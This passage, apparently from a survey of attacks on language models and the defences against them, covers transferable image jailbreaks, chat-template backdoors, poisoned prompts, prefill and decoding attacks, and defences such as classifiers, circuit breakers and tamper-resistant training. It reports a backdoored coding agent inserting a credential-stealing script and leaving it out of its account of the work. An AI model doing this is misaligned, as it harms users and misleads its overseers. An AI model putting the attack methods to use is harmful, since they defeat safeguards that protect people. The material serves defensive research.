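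Images did, however, transfer between near copies of a model. Four of the models had started from identical components and differed only in the data used to train them further. An image made for one raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. The effect weakened with more training. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, against about 30% without an attack. Images optimised against eight near copies of a target transferred almost perfectly, except when the target's training had begun with only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this connection largely determines whether an image transfers.

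They also suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. They count roughly 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they used, compared with at most 10^100 strings in a well-known word-based attack. The search can therefore settle on an image that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model. Optimising against eight models took about as many steps as optimising against one, which fits this explanation.

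In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that very small changes to the attacked model's weights could stop an image from working. They developed a method meant to make images depend less on the peculiarities of one model. They made the images on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and tried up to 100 different images for each harmful request. The table gives the range of results over three collections of requests, and the result with a single image on one of them.

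| Target | Up to 100 images per request | One image per request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 44–73% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP | 28–92% | 55% |
| Idefics3 | 36–66% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2–10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3–28% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6–19% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1–3% | 2% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 70% on the three hosted models (Gemini, Claude and GPT-5). For GPT-5 on one collection, the improvement was from one success in 100 requests to two. The high rates on LLaVA-v1.6, InstructBLIP and Idefics3 seem to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, but the paper's main comparison had no control with ordinary images, and models with weak safety training would have answered some of the requests anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, compared each optimised image with the picture the search had started from.

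Attacks that change a model's tone may transfer to other models more easily than attacks that defeat its refusals. Zhang and colleagues used one version of MiniGPT-4 to make images meant to produce positive answers. On LLaVA, the images raised the share of positive answers from 13% to 47%, though the researchers picked the best of ten versions of each image. On GPT-4o, the images did not raise the share, which was 23%, compared with 28% for unaltered pictures.

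Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, and researchers have been more optimistic about finding them in newer work. The subtitle of *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes its jailbreaks as transferable and universal, and the subtitle of *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes its attacks on frontier models as highly transferable. An attack that makes a model misread a picture can transfer well without overcoming refusals, so researchers need to test the transfer of such attacks separately from that of jailbreaks.

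For now, poor transfer gives hosted models real protection. The attacker has to submit one image after another without knowing why each fails, which gives the provider a chance to notice. Outsiders also don't have eight near copies of a secret model. A company that hosts a lightly modified open-weight model probably has less protection, because an attacker can download the original.

### Altered templates, prompts and settings

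An attacker who can get a victim to install an altered file doesn't need an attack that transfers between models. A downloaded model often comes with recommended generation settings and a chat template, which is a small program. Volunteers repackage many models to run on ordinary hardware, and users tend to trust a version that many others have downloaded.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed the models' chat templates but not their weights. When a user's message contained a particular phrase, the template added a hidden instruction. Across 18 models, the phrase reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, it made models insert links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. When the phrase was absent, the models behaved normally and the researchers measured no loss of quality.

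Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with other software. On one set of tasks, the hidden instruction took control of 61% of runs with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. They don't count Qwen's lower rate as a sign of safety, because it often ran out of room for its reasoning or its reasoning covered only the user's task. In a small demonstration, a coding agent added a script to a web application it was building and didn't mention the script in its account of the work. The script stole login credentials from a person who opened the application.

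The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and later removed them. The site's security scan didn't flag the models because it checks for malware and unsafe code, not instructions addressed to a model. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Some of the researchers work for a security company, which has an interest in the problem, but *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness and tests it on six open and three closed models. Both papers report research demonstrations rather than criminal attacks.

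A template can weaken a model's refusals even without a hidden instruction. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-2's refusals depended on the chat format. Altered generation settings can also weaken refusals. Huang and colleagues substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from aligned models by varying settings such as the temperature. In their attack, the person running the model chose the settings, but a distributor could also supply unsafe settings to other users.

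People also share prompts. *PARASITE* (2025) considers an attacker who uploads a prompt that seems to turn a model into a helpful history tutor. The prompt works well on most questions but produces false answers to a few chosen by the attacker. A soft prompt can carry the same risk. *PoisonPrompt* (2023) describes one that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the user's question. A careful user might spot a strange sentence in a written prompt, but can't check a soft prompt by reading it because it is a file of optimised numbers.

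### Checking where a component came from

A digital signature identifies who published a file, and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, shows whether anyone has changed it since. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signatures together with reproducible builds, which let others recreate a file from its sources, and a list of every component in the package. These checks catch tampering after publication, but they don't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the signature and hash will both be valid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that hash checks also miss the harmful effects of shared plugins on a model's behaviour.

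Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded chat template with the one the model's original developer published. This works even when a volunteer has repackaged the weights, because the template is readable text. But many organisations adapt templates for good reasons, so the comparison also raises false alarms. A scanner that looked for suspicious combinations of commands would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, though an attacker who expected the scan could disguise them.

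A soft prompt from an unknown source is harder to check because there may be no trusted original to compare it with, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger. Users mostly have to rely on knowing who made a soft prompt.

### What inspecting the answer adds

A filter that checks a model's output can classify the actual response, which a filter that checks only the input has to predict. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) measured the difference for a filter that Meta released for conversations about images. They used the filter's weights to alter the images in 100 harmful conversations so that the filter would label the conversations safe.

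| What the filter judged | Missed without an attack | Missed after small image changes | Missed after unlimited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 21% | 70% | 82% |
| The answer | 6% | 22% | 27% |

The filter did better on answers than on requests, partly because requests can be ambiguous. If somebody asks how to buy "this" and sends a picture of several objects, it's unclear which one they mean. Another reason is that the attacker controls the image but not the wording of the answer. In a separate test on conversations without images, optimised text in the user's request made the filter miss 30% of harmful answers, while the same kind of text in the answer made it miss 75%. An attacker who can prefill an answer controls some of its wording.

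*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) covers attacks that make the filter reject harmless conversations, which could block legitimate users. Chi and colleagues had thought this would not be a useful goal for an attacker. When users asked new questions about harmless images, the same filter flagged between 54% and 69% of those altered by an existing attack and none of the unaltered ones.

The provider of a hosted model can inspect its output, but no outside party can do so when someone attacks an open-weight model on their own computer. A victim who has installed an altered component could run an output filter, but a filter for dangerous or abusive content is not designed to catch a wrong date or an overly optimistic reading of a chart.

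An agent may do harm through an action that nobody reviews. Most of the defences Fogel and colleagues tested made little difference, because they deal with instructions in the material an agent reads, and the altered template adds its instruction elsewhere. One defence reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks. A developer who read the finished web application, rather than the agent's account of it, could have found the added script.

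## What providers of hosted models can close off

A company that runs a model on its own computers decides how much of the decoding process its customers can see or control. It can hide token probabilities, reject prefills and fix the sampling settings. It can also adjust the decoding to favour refusals, or have another model check each answer before it reaches the customer. Each of these measures either takes a useful feature away from developers or gives users slower answers or needless refusals.

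### What the exposed features are for

Most customers who could exploit these features are software developers whose programs call the model through an application programming interface (API). They have ordinary reasons to want each feature.

| Feature | Ordinary use | What developers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Seeing how sure the model is of a label, so that a person can check the doubtful cases | A cheap measure of confidence |
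| Score adjustments | Banning a word, or limiting the answer to a few labels | A guarantee, in place of which they must check the output and try again |
| Sampling settings | Consistent answers for testing, varied ones for creative work | Control over how much answers vary |
| Prefill | Fixing the format, skipping introductions, keeping a character in role | A fixed opening, in place of which they must give instructions that the model may ignore |
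| Structured output | Data that another program can read | Any guarantee of the format |

Score adjustments are the easiest to abuse, because enforced decoding works by adding a number to a chosen token's logit. Removing the sampling settings stops an attacker from raising the temperature, but the attacker can still try repeatedly at the default setting by sending only text.

Providers can hide token probabilities, but this does not stop every attack. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) attacked Google's hosted models using only five token probabilities per step. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers 4.19 out of 5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro but only 2.52 for the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash. The attack in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no probabilities. It needs only text replies and a service that continues a supplied opening, and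 it had the highest average score in 20 of 24 comparisons with attacks that reword the prompt.

Both attacks relied on prefill, where the service continues an answer that the customer has started. A provider that hides the probabilities but still accepts prefills therefore prevents less than it might seem. Removing prefill is more important than hiding the probabilities, and prefill can also be used as an attack on its own.

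### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic once recommended prefilling to its customers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, whose sample code uses a June 2024 version of Claude, explains that a program can supply the opening brace of a JSON object to make the model go straight to the data. Supplying a character's name could help the model stay in role during a long conversation.

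Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, doesn't accept prefills, so the conversation must end with a user's message. In June, a customer posted an error message with this explanation on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list further restrictions on later models.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What the interface rejects |
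|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Prefill |
| Opus 4.7 | April | Temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default |
| Fable 5 | June | Prefill, and switching off the model's reasoning |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default |
| Fable 5.1 | September | Forcing the model to call a tool |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Prefill and the sampling settings |

The table lists only the restrictions that stand out for each model. Anthropic warned developers that code written for Haiku 4.5 can break on its successor, Haiku 5.5, because prefill and the sampling settings "can each return a 400 error", the standard code for an invalid request. In August it also removed the three sampling settings from the main request functions of its Python software. Some older models remain more permissive. In November, Anthropic still described the effect of changing the temperature in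 a request to Sonnet 4.6.

These changes block several attacks that outsiders could otherwise run, but that doesn't show why Anthropic made them. In its entry on prefill, Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Fable 5.1 tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead, and gives no reason. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which outlines the safety tests, doesn't mention prefill. Safety is one possible motive. Another is that a model that reasons before it answers has no obvious place for a prefilled opening.

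Anthropic's interface also returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks. When a customer sends those blocks back, the interface checks that nobody has altered the preceding conversation. Anthropic says it added this check because of illicit distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's output. The encryption and the check should also make it harder to plant text in the model's reasoning, which was how the FAR.AI team attacked most reasoning models. Anthropic never returns Fable 5's raw reasoning, so a customer couldn't read harmful material there if the final answer were a refusal.

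The removal of prefill caused trouble for legitimate users. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a developer who writes as ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no transition period. The developer also published a package that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the answer that way. The person who posted the error message suggested that at least 70% of requests to Opus were failing in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, and couldn't tell which company had changed something. Both accounts describe working software that suddenly failed, but neither measures the overall disruption.

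Replacing a prefill with an instruction improves safety because the model can decline to follow an instruction, as most of the models tested did in the enforced-decoding experiments.

Structured output, the kind of feature that grammar attacks exploit, is still available. Anthropic recommends it to developers who need data in a guaranteed format but can no longer force the model to call a tool. The risk depends on which formats a service allows. For example, if a data template includes a free-text field, the model can use that field to decline.

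### OpenAI, Google and the hosts of open-weight models

Other companies have set different limits. OpenAI's chat interface has long let developers see some token probabilities and adjust the logits of chosen tokens. Its reasoning models are more restricted. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, developers could set the temperature or top-p, or request token probabilities, only with the model's reasoning turned off. Structured output remained available on the GPT-5 models, and the grammar attack on GPT-5 used a commercial service.

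Google has been more permissive. When Wang and colleagues tested Gemini for *JULI*, its interface returned the five most probable tokens at each step. In September 2026, the study of text-only interfaces accessed Gemini-3.5-Flash through Google's own API, so the API still let users write the start of a response for the model to continue.

The same study accessed three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that run models. A host that rejected prefills for such a model would not stop anyone who can run a copy. People who lack the hardware, which is expensive for the largest open-weight models, could switch to another host, so the restriction would achieve little unless most hosts adopted it. This problem doesn't arise for a model that only one company can run.

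### Pushing the first tokens towards a refusal

A provider can also apply the calculation behind a steering attack in reverse, to make refusals more likely. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that when a jailbreak prompt makes a compliant opening the most probable one, the tokens that begin a refusal usually remain among the top candidates, so a moderate increase in their probabilities can make a refusal the most probable opening again.

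The push comes from a second copy of the model with extra safety training. Xu and colleagues had the original model answer 36 harmful requests, kept the clear refusals and fine-tuned the copy on them. As the model writes, software gives each candidate token x the score

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for the token, p′(x) is the copy's, and α is the strength, set to 3. Only tokens that both models rank highly are eligible, and the software rescales their scores to add up to one.

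Suppose a jailbreak prompt has lowered the original model's probability of refusing to 0.10, while the copy's is 0.35. The score for refusing is 0.10 + 3 × 0.25, or 0.85. The copy alone would usually comply, but the formula triples the difference between the two models. It also does this when the copy is too cautious. If the original model would refuse a harmless question about household chemicals 2% of the time and the copy 20%, the combination refuses it 56% of the time.

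Xu and colleagues applied the formula only to the first two tokens and let the original model write the rest. This limits the extra caution and keeps the method fast, adding 3% to the time per token for Llama-2 and 7% for Vicuna. On Vicuna, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence and between 0% and 9% with it. These rates come from searching the responses for refusal phrases, but GPT-4's ratings of harmfulness also fell. On a five-point scale, the average ratings for the six attacks dropped from between 3.6 and 4.9 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

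The defence made ordinary answers slightly worse. On MT-Bench, which scores instruction-following out of ten, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2 from 6.38 to 6.07. A rival defence, which has Llama-2 check its own answers for harm, cut the model's score much further, to 1.31. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama-2 often mistook harmless answers for harmful ones. However, MT-Bench is a weak test of needless refusals because it contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

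Because SafeDecoding changes only the opening, it shares the main weakness of shallow safety training. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then complied. A phrase search could count such a response as a successful defence. All six attacks worked through the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against a prefill that replaces the opening.

### Taking back part of an answer

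Intervening throughout the answer could catch harm that appears later, but it can also ruin harmless answers. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from an unsafe version of itself at every token. At the highest steering strength, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

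CARE intervenes only when a safety filter, called the guard model, detects a problem. It holds back the newest 40 tokens, so the user sees the text after a short delay. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model checks the request and the answer so far. If it classifies the text as unsafe, CARE deletes the held-back tokens and returns the model to its earlier state. The model then writes a brief criticism of its answer, which replaces the deleted text and steers what follows. CARE can repeat this up to five times, and the user never sees the discarded versions.

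With this method, 4.53% of answers were harmful. When the software deleted the text and let the model try again without self-criticism, 10.06% were harmful, so most of the improvement came from the self-criticism. The self-criticism reduced quality only slightly. A judge preferred CARE's answers to GPT-4o's in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the version without self-criticism.

Users waited for an average of 57 tokens per answer, which is a little over a second at 50 tokens per second, not counting the time the guard model needs. Allowing more retries lowered the share of harmful answers to about 4.5% but no further. Holding back more text worked better, because the software can't take back words that the user has already seen. With an average wait of about 120 tokens, only about 1% of answers were harmful, but quality also fell.

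Hu and colleagues also tried a version that stops checking after the first alarm and steers the rest of the answer. In a test with strong steering in place of self-criticism, this version cut the wait from 58 tokens to 40 and the share of harmful answers from 4.57% to 3.54%, but lowered the quality score from 49.6 to 45.4. Providers can therefore choose, to some extent, between a shorter delay and higher quality.

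The experiments used one small model and a standard set of safety questions, so they don't show what a determined attacker could get past the guard. The quality score also combines needless refusals with other faults, so it is hard to tell how many harmless requests the system refused.

### Filters on requests and answers

Many providers run safety filters, also called classifiers, on requests and answers instead of changing the decoding. An output classifier is a natural defence against decoding attacks because it evaluates the text itself, whether a prefill, a high temperature or a clever prompt produced it.

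*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version. At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service can cut the answer off as soon as the estimate is too high. A cost value model makes the same kind of prediction, but an attacker uses it to find harmful continuations.

The researchers tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of them succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were running. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

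Human attackers provided a harder test. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that extracts detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants got through all eight challenge questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

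In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which addressed a weakness of output classifiers that read the answer in isolation. If a user asks the model to replace the names of chemicals with the names of fruit, the answer may look like a cooking recipe. The new classifier therefore reads the answer together with the conversation. Because this takes a lot of computation, a classifier that needs less screens all the traffic first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. The final system used one-fortieth of the computation of the new classifier alone and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

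These are the strongest published results for any defence covered here, though Anthropic's own staff carried out both studies. Both studies cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons, which is partly why the refusal rates were low. A filter that also had to recognise fraud or harassment would face many more borderline cases.

Anthropic now builds classifiers into its products and runs them on requests to Fable 5 and on the model's answers as it writes them. When a classifier blocks an exchange, the developer's program receives a refusal, sometimes with a category such as biology or cybersecurity. The developer can have another Claude model take over the request, which makes a mistaken refusal less disruptive.

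In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that it refused before producing any output. In September it resumed charging for these refusals in three categories, including biology, because it had measured few false alarms in them. Cybersecurity was not among the three, which suggests that false alarms are more common there. Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about software flaws, so a filter has more trouble telling them apart.

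Providers can also look for patterns across many requests. Repeated sampling, and attacks that build an answer through a text-only interface, may take hundreds of requests where an ordinary user would send one. In October, Anthropic introduced profiles that let a company reselling its models identify the customer behind each request, so that Anthropic can ban one person without cutting off the whole company. This monitoring requires records that some customers don't want a provider to keep. Anthropic offers Fable 5 only to customers who agree to let it retain their data for 30 days.

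## What can be built into open-weight models

Most of a hosted provider's defences stop working once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters, write a different decoder and keep no records. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open-weight models, concludes that there are many ways to compromise such models and few to defend them. Before release, a developer can still train the model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

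Either kind of protection has to withstand attacks that take very different amounts of effort. A prefill takes almost no computation, a soft prompt takes a short optimisation, and fine-tuning takes more memory and some suitable text. A defence that stops one of these attacks may do nothing against the next.

### Teaching a model to return to refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues, who described shallow safety alignment, tried to correct it with training examples that nobody would naturally write. Each example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The software cuts the harmful answer off after k tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and the model learns to continue with the refusal. Training minimises the average of

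−α ln P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − (1 − α) ln P(y′ | x′)

In the second term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, so the term discourages changes to the model's normal behaviour. The weight α was 0.2. The value of k was zero in half of the harmful examples, which makes them ordinary refusals, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest.

Ordinary safety training mainly makes a model unlikely to start a harmful response. Prefill attacks supply the start and rely on the model to continue it, and training on these examples makes that continuation unlikely too. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat this extra training, using 256 harmful examples, and repeated several attacks.

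| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training worked best against prefills, which it closely imitates, and least well against optimised text, which still succeeded half as often as before on one set of requests. It had little effect on ordinary use. A judge preferred the model's answers to a reference in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%, and scores for mathematics and programming hardly changed.

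The prefills in this test were well within the 100 tokens that the training covered and, like the training examples, came from a jailbroken model's harmful answers. Prefills tailored to the retrained model, like those the FAR.AI team wrote for newer models, would be a harder test. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the model's refusals.

Later methods extend the effect of safety training further into the answer without changing the decoder. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as a standard method on all three models tested. According to the paper, this made the models more resistant to prefills. As with the recovery examples, the improvement is in the weights, so it remains when somebody else runs the model.

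### Defences that need the operator's help

Many published defences combine trained weights with software that the operator has to run. SafeThinker, by Fang and colleagues, first uses a small classifier to sort requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain, based on the model's internal state. It blocks requests classified as harmful and sends those classified as harmless to a copy of the model that has had recovery training like that of Qi and colleagues. For uncertain requests, decoding software compares the original model with the copy at each token and uses the copy's choice when the two differ strongly.

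Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The full system reduced the success rate of prefills from more than two-thirds to between 3.3% and 5.5%, but the retrained copy alone reduced it to 0.6% at every prefill length tested. The full system's result depended heavily on the copy because the classifier often mistook prefilled requests for harmless ones. When the original model, rather than the copy, answered those requests, prefills succeeded about 40% of the time.

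The classifier and the decoding software helped more against jailbreaks that depend on wording. Against one that hides the request inside layers of fiction, the retrained copy alone failed 6.6% of the time and the full system never failed. The full system is useful to a company hosting the model, but an attacker with the files would leave out the classifier and the decoding software. A developer who wanted to protect a released model would have to publish the retrained copy and withhold the original.

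| Defence | Where it operates | Still present when an attacker runs the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Weights | Yes, until the attacker edits the weights |
| Staged safety training | Weights | Yes, until the attacker edits the weights |
| SafeThinker's retrained copy | Weights | Yes, if the developer releases only the copy |
| SafeThinker's classifier and decoding | Software around the model | No |
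| Any-Depth Alignment | Software that inserts tokens during the answer | No |

*Any-Depth Alignment* is easy to mistake for a built-in defense because the signal for harm comes from the model itself. But whoever runs the model must insert tokens to make that signal clear, and a person who wants the harmful answer has no reason to do so.

### Adversarial training on altered embeddings

Recovery examples prepare a model for one known kind of attack. Adversarial training is more general. It searches for the input that currently works best against the model, trains the model to respond safely to it, and repeats. In its usual form, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

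max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all permitted changes δ

where x is an input, y the desired output and L the loss. The inner search makes the problem as hard as possible, and the outer one improves the model on it.

Adversarial training is very slow when each attack is found by searching over words. An earlier method, R2D2, needed 2,565 forward passes to produce one attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) altered the embeddings of the request directly, which took ten forward and ten backward passes. One update of the weights took about 3 seconds instead of 26 minutes, and they put the saving over all of training at a factor of 299 or more.

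For each harmful request, the software finds a δ that makes a harmful answer ŷ more likely. It then adjusts the weights to lower

−ln P(y | x + δ) + ln P(ŷ | x + δ)

where y is a refusal. Suppose the altered embeddings leave the refusal with a probability of 0.2 and raise the harmful answer to 0.5. The loss is then 0.9. If training brings the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the loss falls to −4.5. Xhonneux and colleagues put a limit on both terms, because a model can otherwise keep lowering the loss long after it has learned to refuse. One version of their method adds ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness, and another penalises departures from the original model instead.

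They tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against three attacks that use real words. The results were strong but uneven. None of the attacks succeeded on one version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, but an attack that keeps rewording the prompt still often worked on another version and on Mistral-7B. The tests covered only 40 requests, so even where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

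The method may not protect against soft prompts. During training, the attack could move each embedding by only 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, whereas a soft prompt can take any values. There is good evidence that training on embeddings protects against attacks in words, which was the paper's main question. Fine-tuning on the same data without the attack produced no improvement.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that a model can seem robust because it has learned to refuse a style of writing. The model trained with R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. It also agreed to a dangerous request phrased in the same polite way. Standard tests had missed the problem, partly because they measured safety with the chat template and general ability without it, and so in effect tested two different models.

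Their own models refused far fewer harmless requests but lost some general ability, and they lost more when trained against stronger attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain mathematically why training on embeddings protects against prompts made of words.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training changes how a model responds to particular inputs. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead tried to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever input leads to them. An attacker may reach those states through a clever prompt, a prefill or a soft prompt, but none of these should work if the states no longer lead to coherent harmful text.

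The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. Let r be the original model's internal state at some layer and r′ the state of the model in training. The loss is

c₁ × max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂ × ‖r − r′‖

The first term applies to harmful text. Its cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so minimising it pushes the new state away from the original model's direction. The second term, which applies to all other text, is the distance between the states, and minimising it keeps the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

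Real states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the original state is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), their cosine is 0.96, and the model is processing harmful text almost as before. If training moves the new state to (4, −3), the cosine is 0. The new state has the same length as the original but no component in the direction that later layers use to continue the answer.

It was hard to get a safety-trained model into a harmful state because it would normally refuse first. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some of the training data, leaving only the harmful answers. When they later prefilled a harmful opening, the model's internal states began to diverge from the original model's during the prefill, before it generated any text.

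The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench for the original models and for the same models with circuit breakers.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prefill | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised text | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Soft prompt | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

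Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%, but the models refused more often. In a test on conversations with real users, the share of requests refused rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. An increase as large as Llama 3's would annoy users even if test scores were unchanged.

Zou and colleagues described the method as independent of the attack, and gave good evidence for this, since training included none of the attacks in the table. But its protection depends on the subject of the harmful request. When they trained separate models on single categories of harm, each resisted best in its own category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection elsewhere than training on a broad one. A developer therefore has to anticipate the subjects attackers will choose, though not necessarily their methods.

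### How the claim fared a month later

The soft-prompt success rates of 10% to 16% stood out to researchers who worked on such attacks. A soft-prompt attacker can set the input vectors to any values, and attacks with that much freedom had succeeded every time in other fields. The low rates could mean that the defence was remarkable or that the attack was weak. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler attacked the same two models with the original code and judge in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

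They changed how the search adjusted the vectors and where it started. They also collected 20 answers during the search instead of judging only one at the end.

| Soft-prompt attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 answers judged | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes added no computation, and Schwinn and Geisler report that they did no further tuning. The original attack was very sensitive to its settings, and it sometimes produced the intended opening and then continued with meaningless repetition. The judge rightly counted those outputs as failures, but the defence was credited for them even though the fault was in the attack.

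Extra tries could account for much of the increase in the last row. Twenty independent tries would have raised even the original attack's success rates to 97% and 87%, though tries on the same request are not independent. The middle row is the fairer comparison because it still used one answer per request, and it is enough to show that the first evaluation greatly overestimated the defence.

The judge's errors don't seem to explain the result. A manual check of 20 attacks the judge had marked as successful found one mistake, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 attacks it had marked as failures, three had succeeded.

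The re-evaluation didn't overturn the results for prefills and attacks written in words. Zou and colleagues had called soft prompts an unrealistically strong threat, and Schwinn and Geisler agreed for hosted models, but anyone with the files can use soft prompts against an open-weight model. Schwinn and Geisler also reported early signs that hand-written jailbreaks were getting past the defence. The defence is also vulnerable to fine-tuning. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the best tampering attack restored most of the biological knowledge that the defence had suppressed.

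A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack is known to be strong. The simplest check is to give the attacker unrealistic freedom. If the attack still fails, it is probably flawed. A tester also has to adapt the attack to the defence, read some of the failed attempts and allow as many tries as a real attacker would have. Few developers have an incentive to test their own methods this way. Kuo and colleagues exposed large failures in special safeguards against misuse using only prefills and abliteration.

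### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

None of these methods is directly aimed at stopping an attacker from changing the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied adversarial training to that problem. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how much dangerous ability the attacker recovers, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next simulated attacker recovers less.

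The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Training then looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. L₁ is low when the attacked model remains safe, L₂ is low when the model before the attack is still good at ordinary tasks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the result of all 64 steps would take a lot of compute, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights.

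The choice of L₁ mattered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model should spread its probability evenly over the possible next words. With this L₁, the model eventually learned to hold the attacker back through all 64 steps of fine-tuning. When L₁ instead rewarded making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

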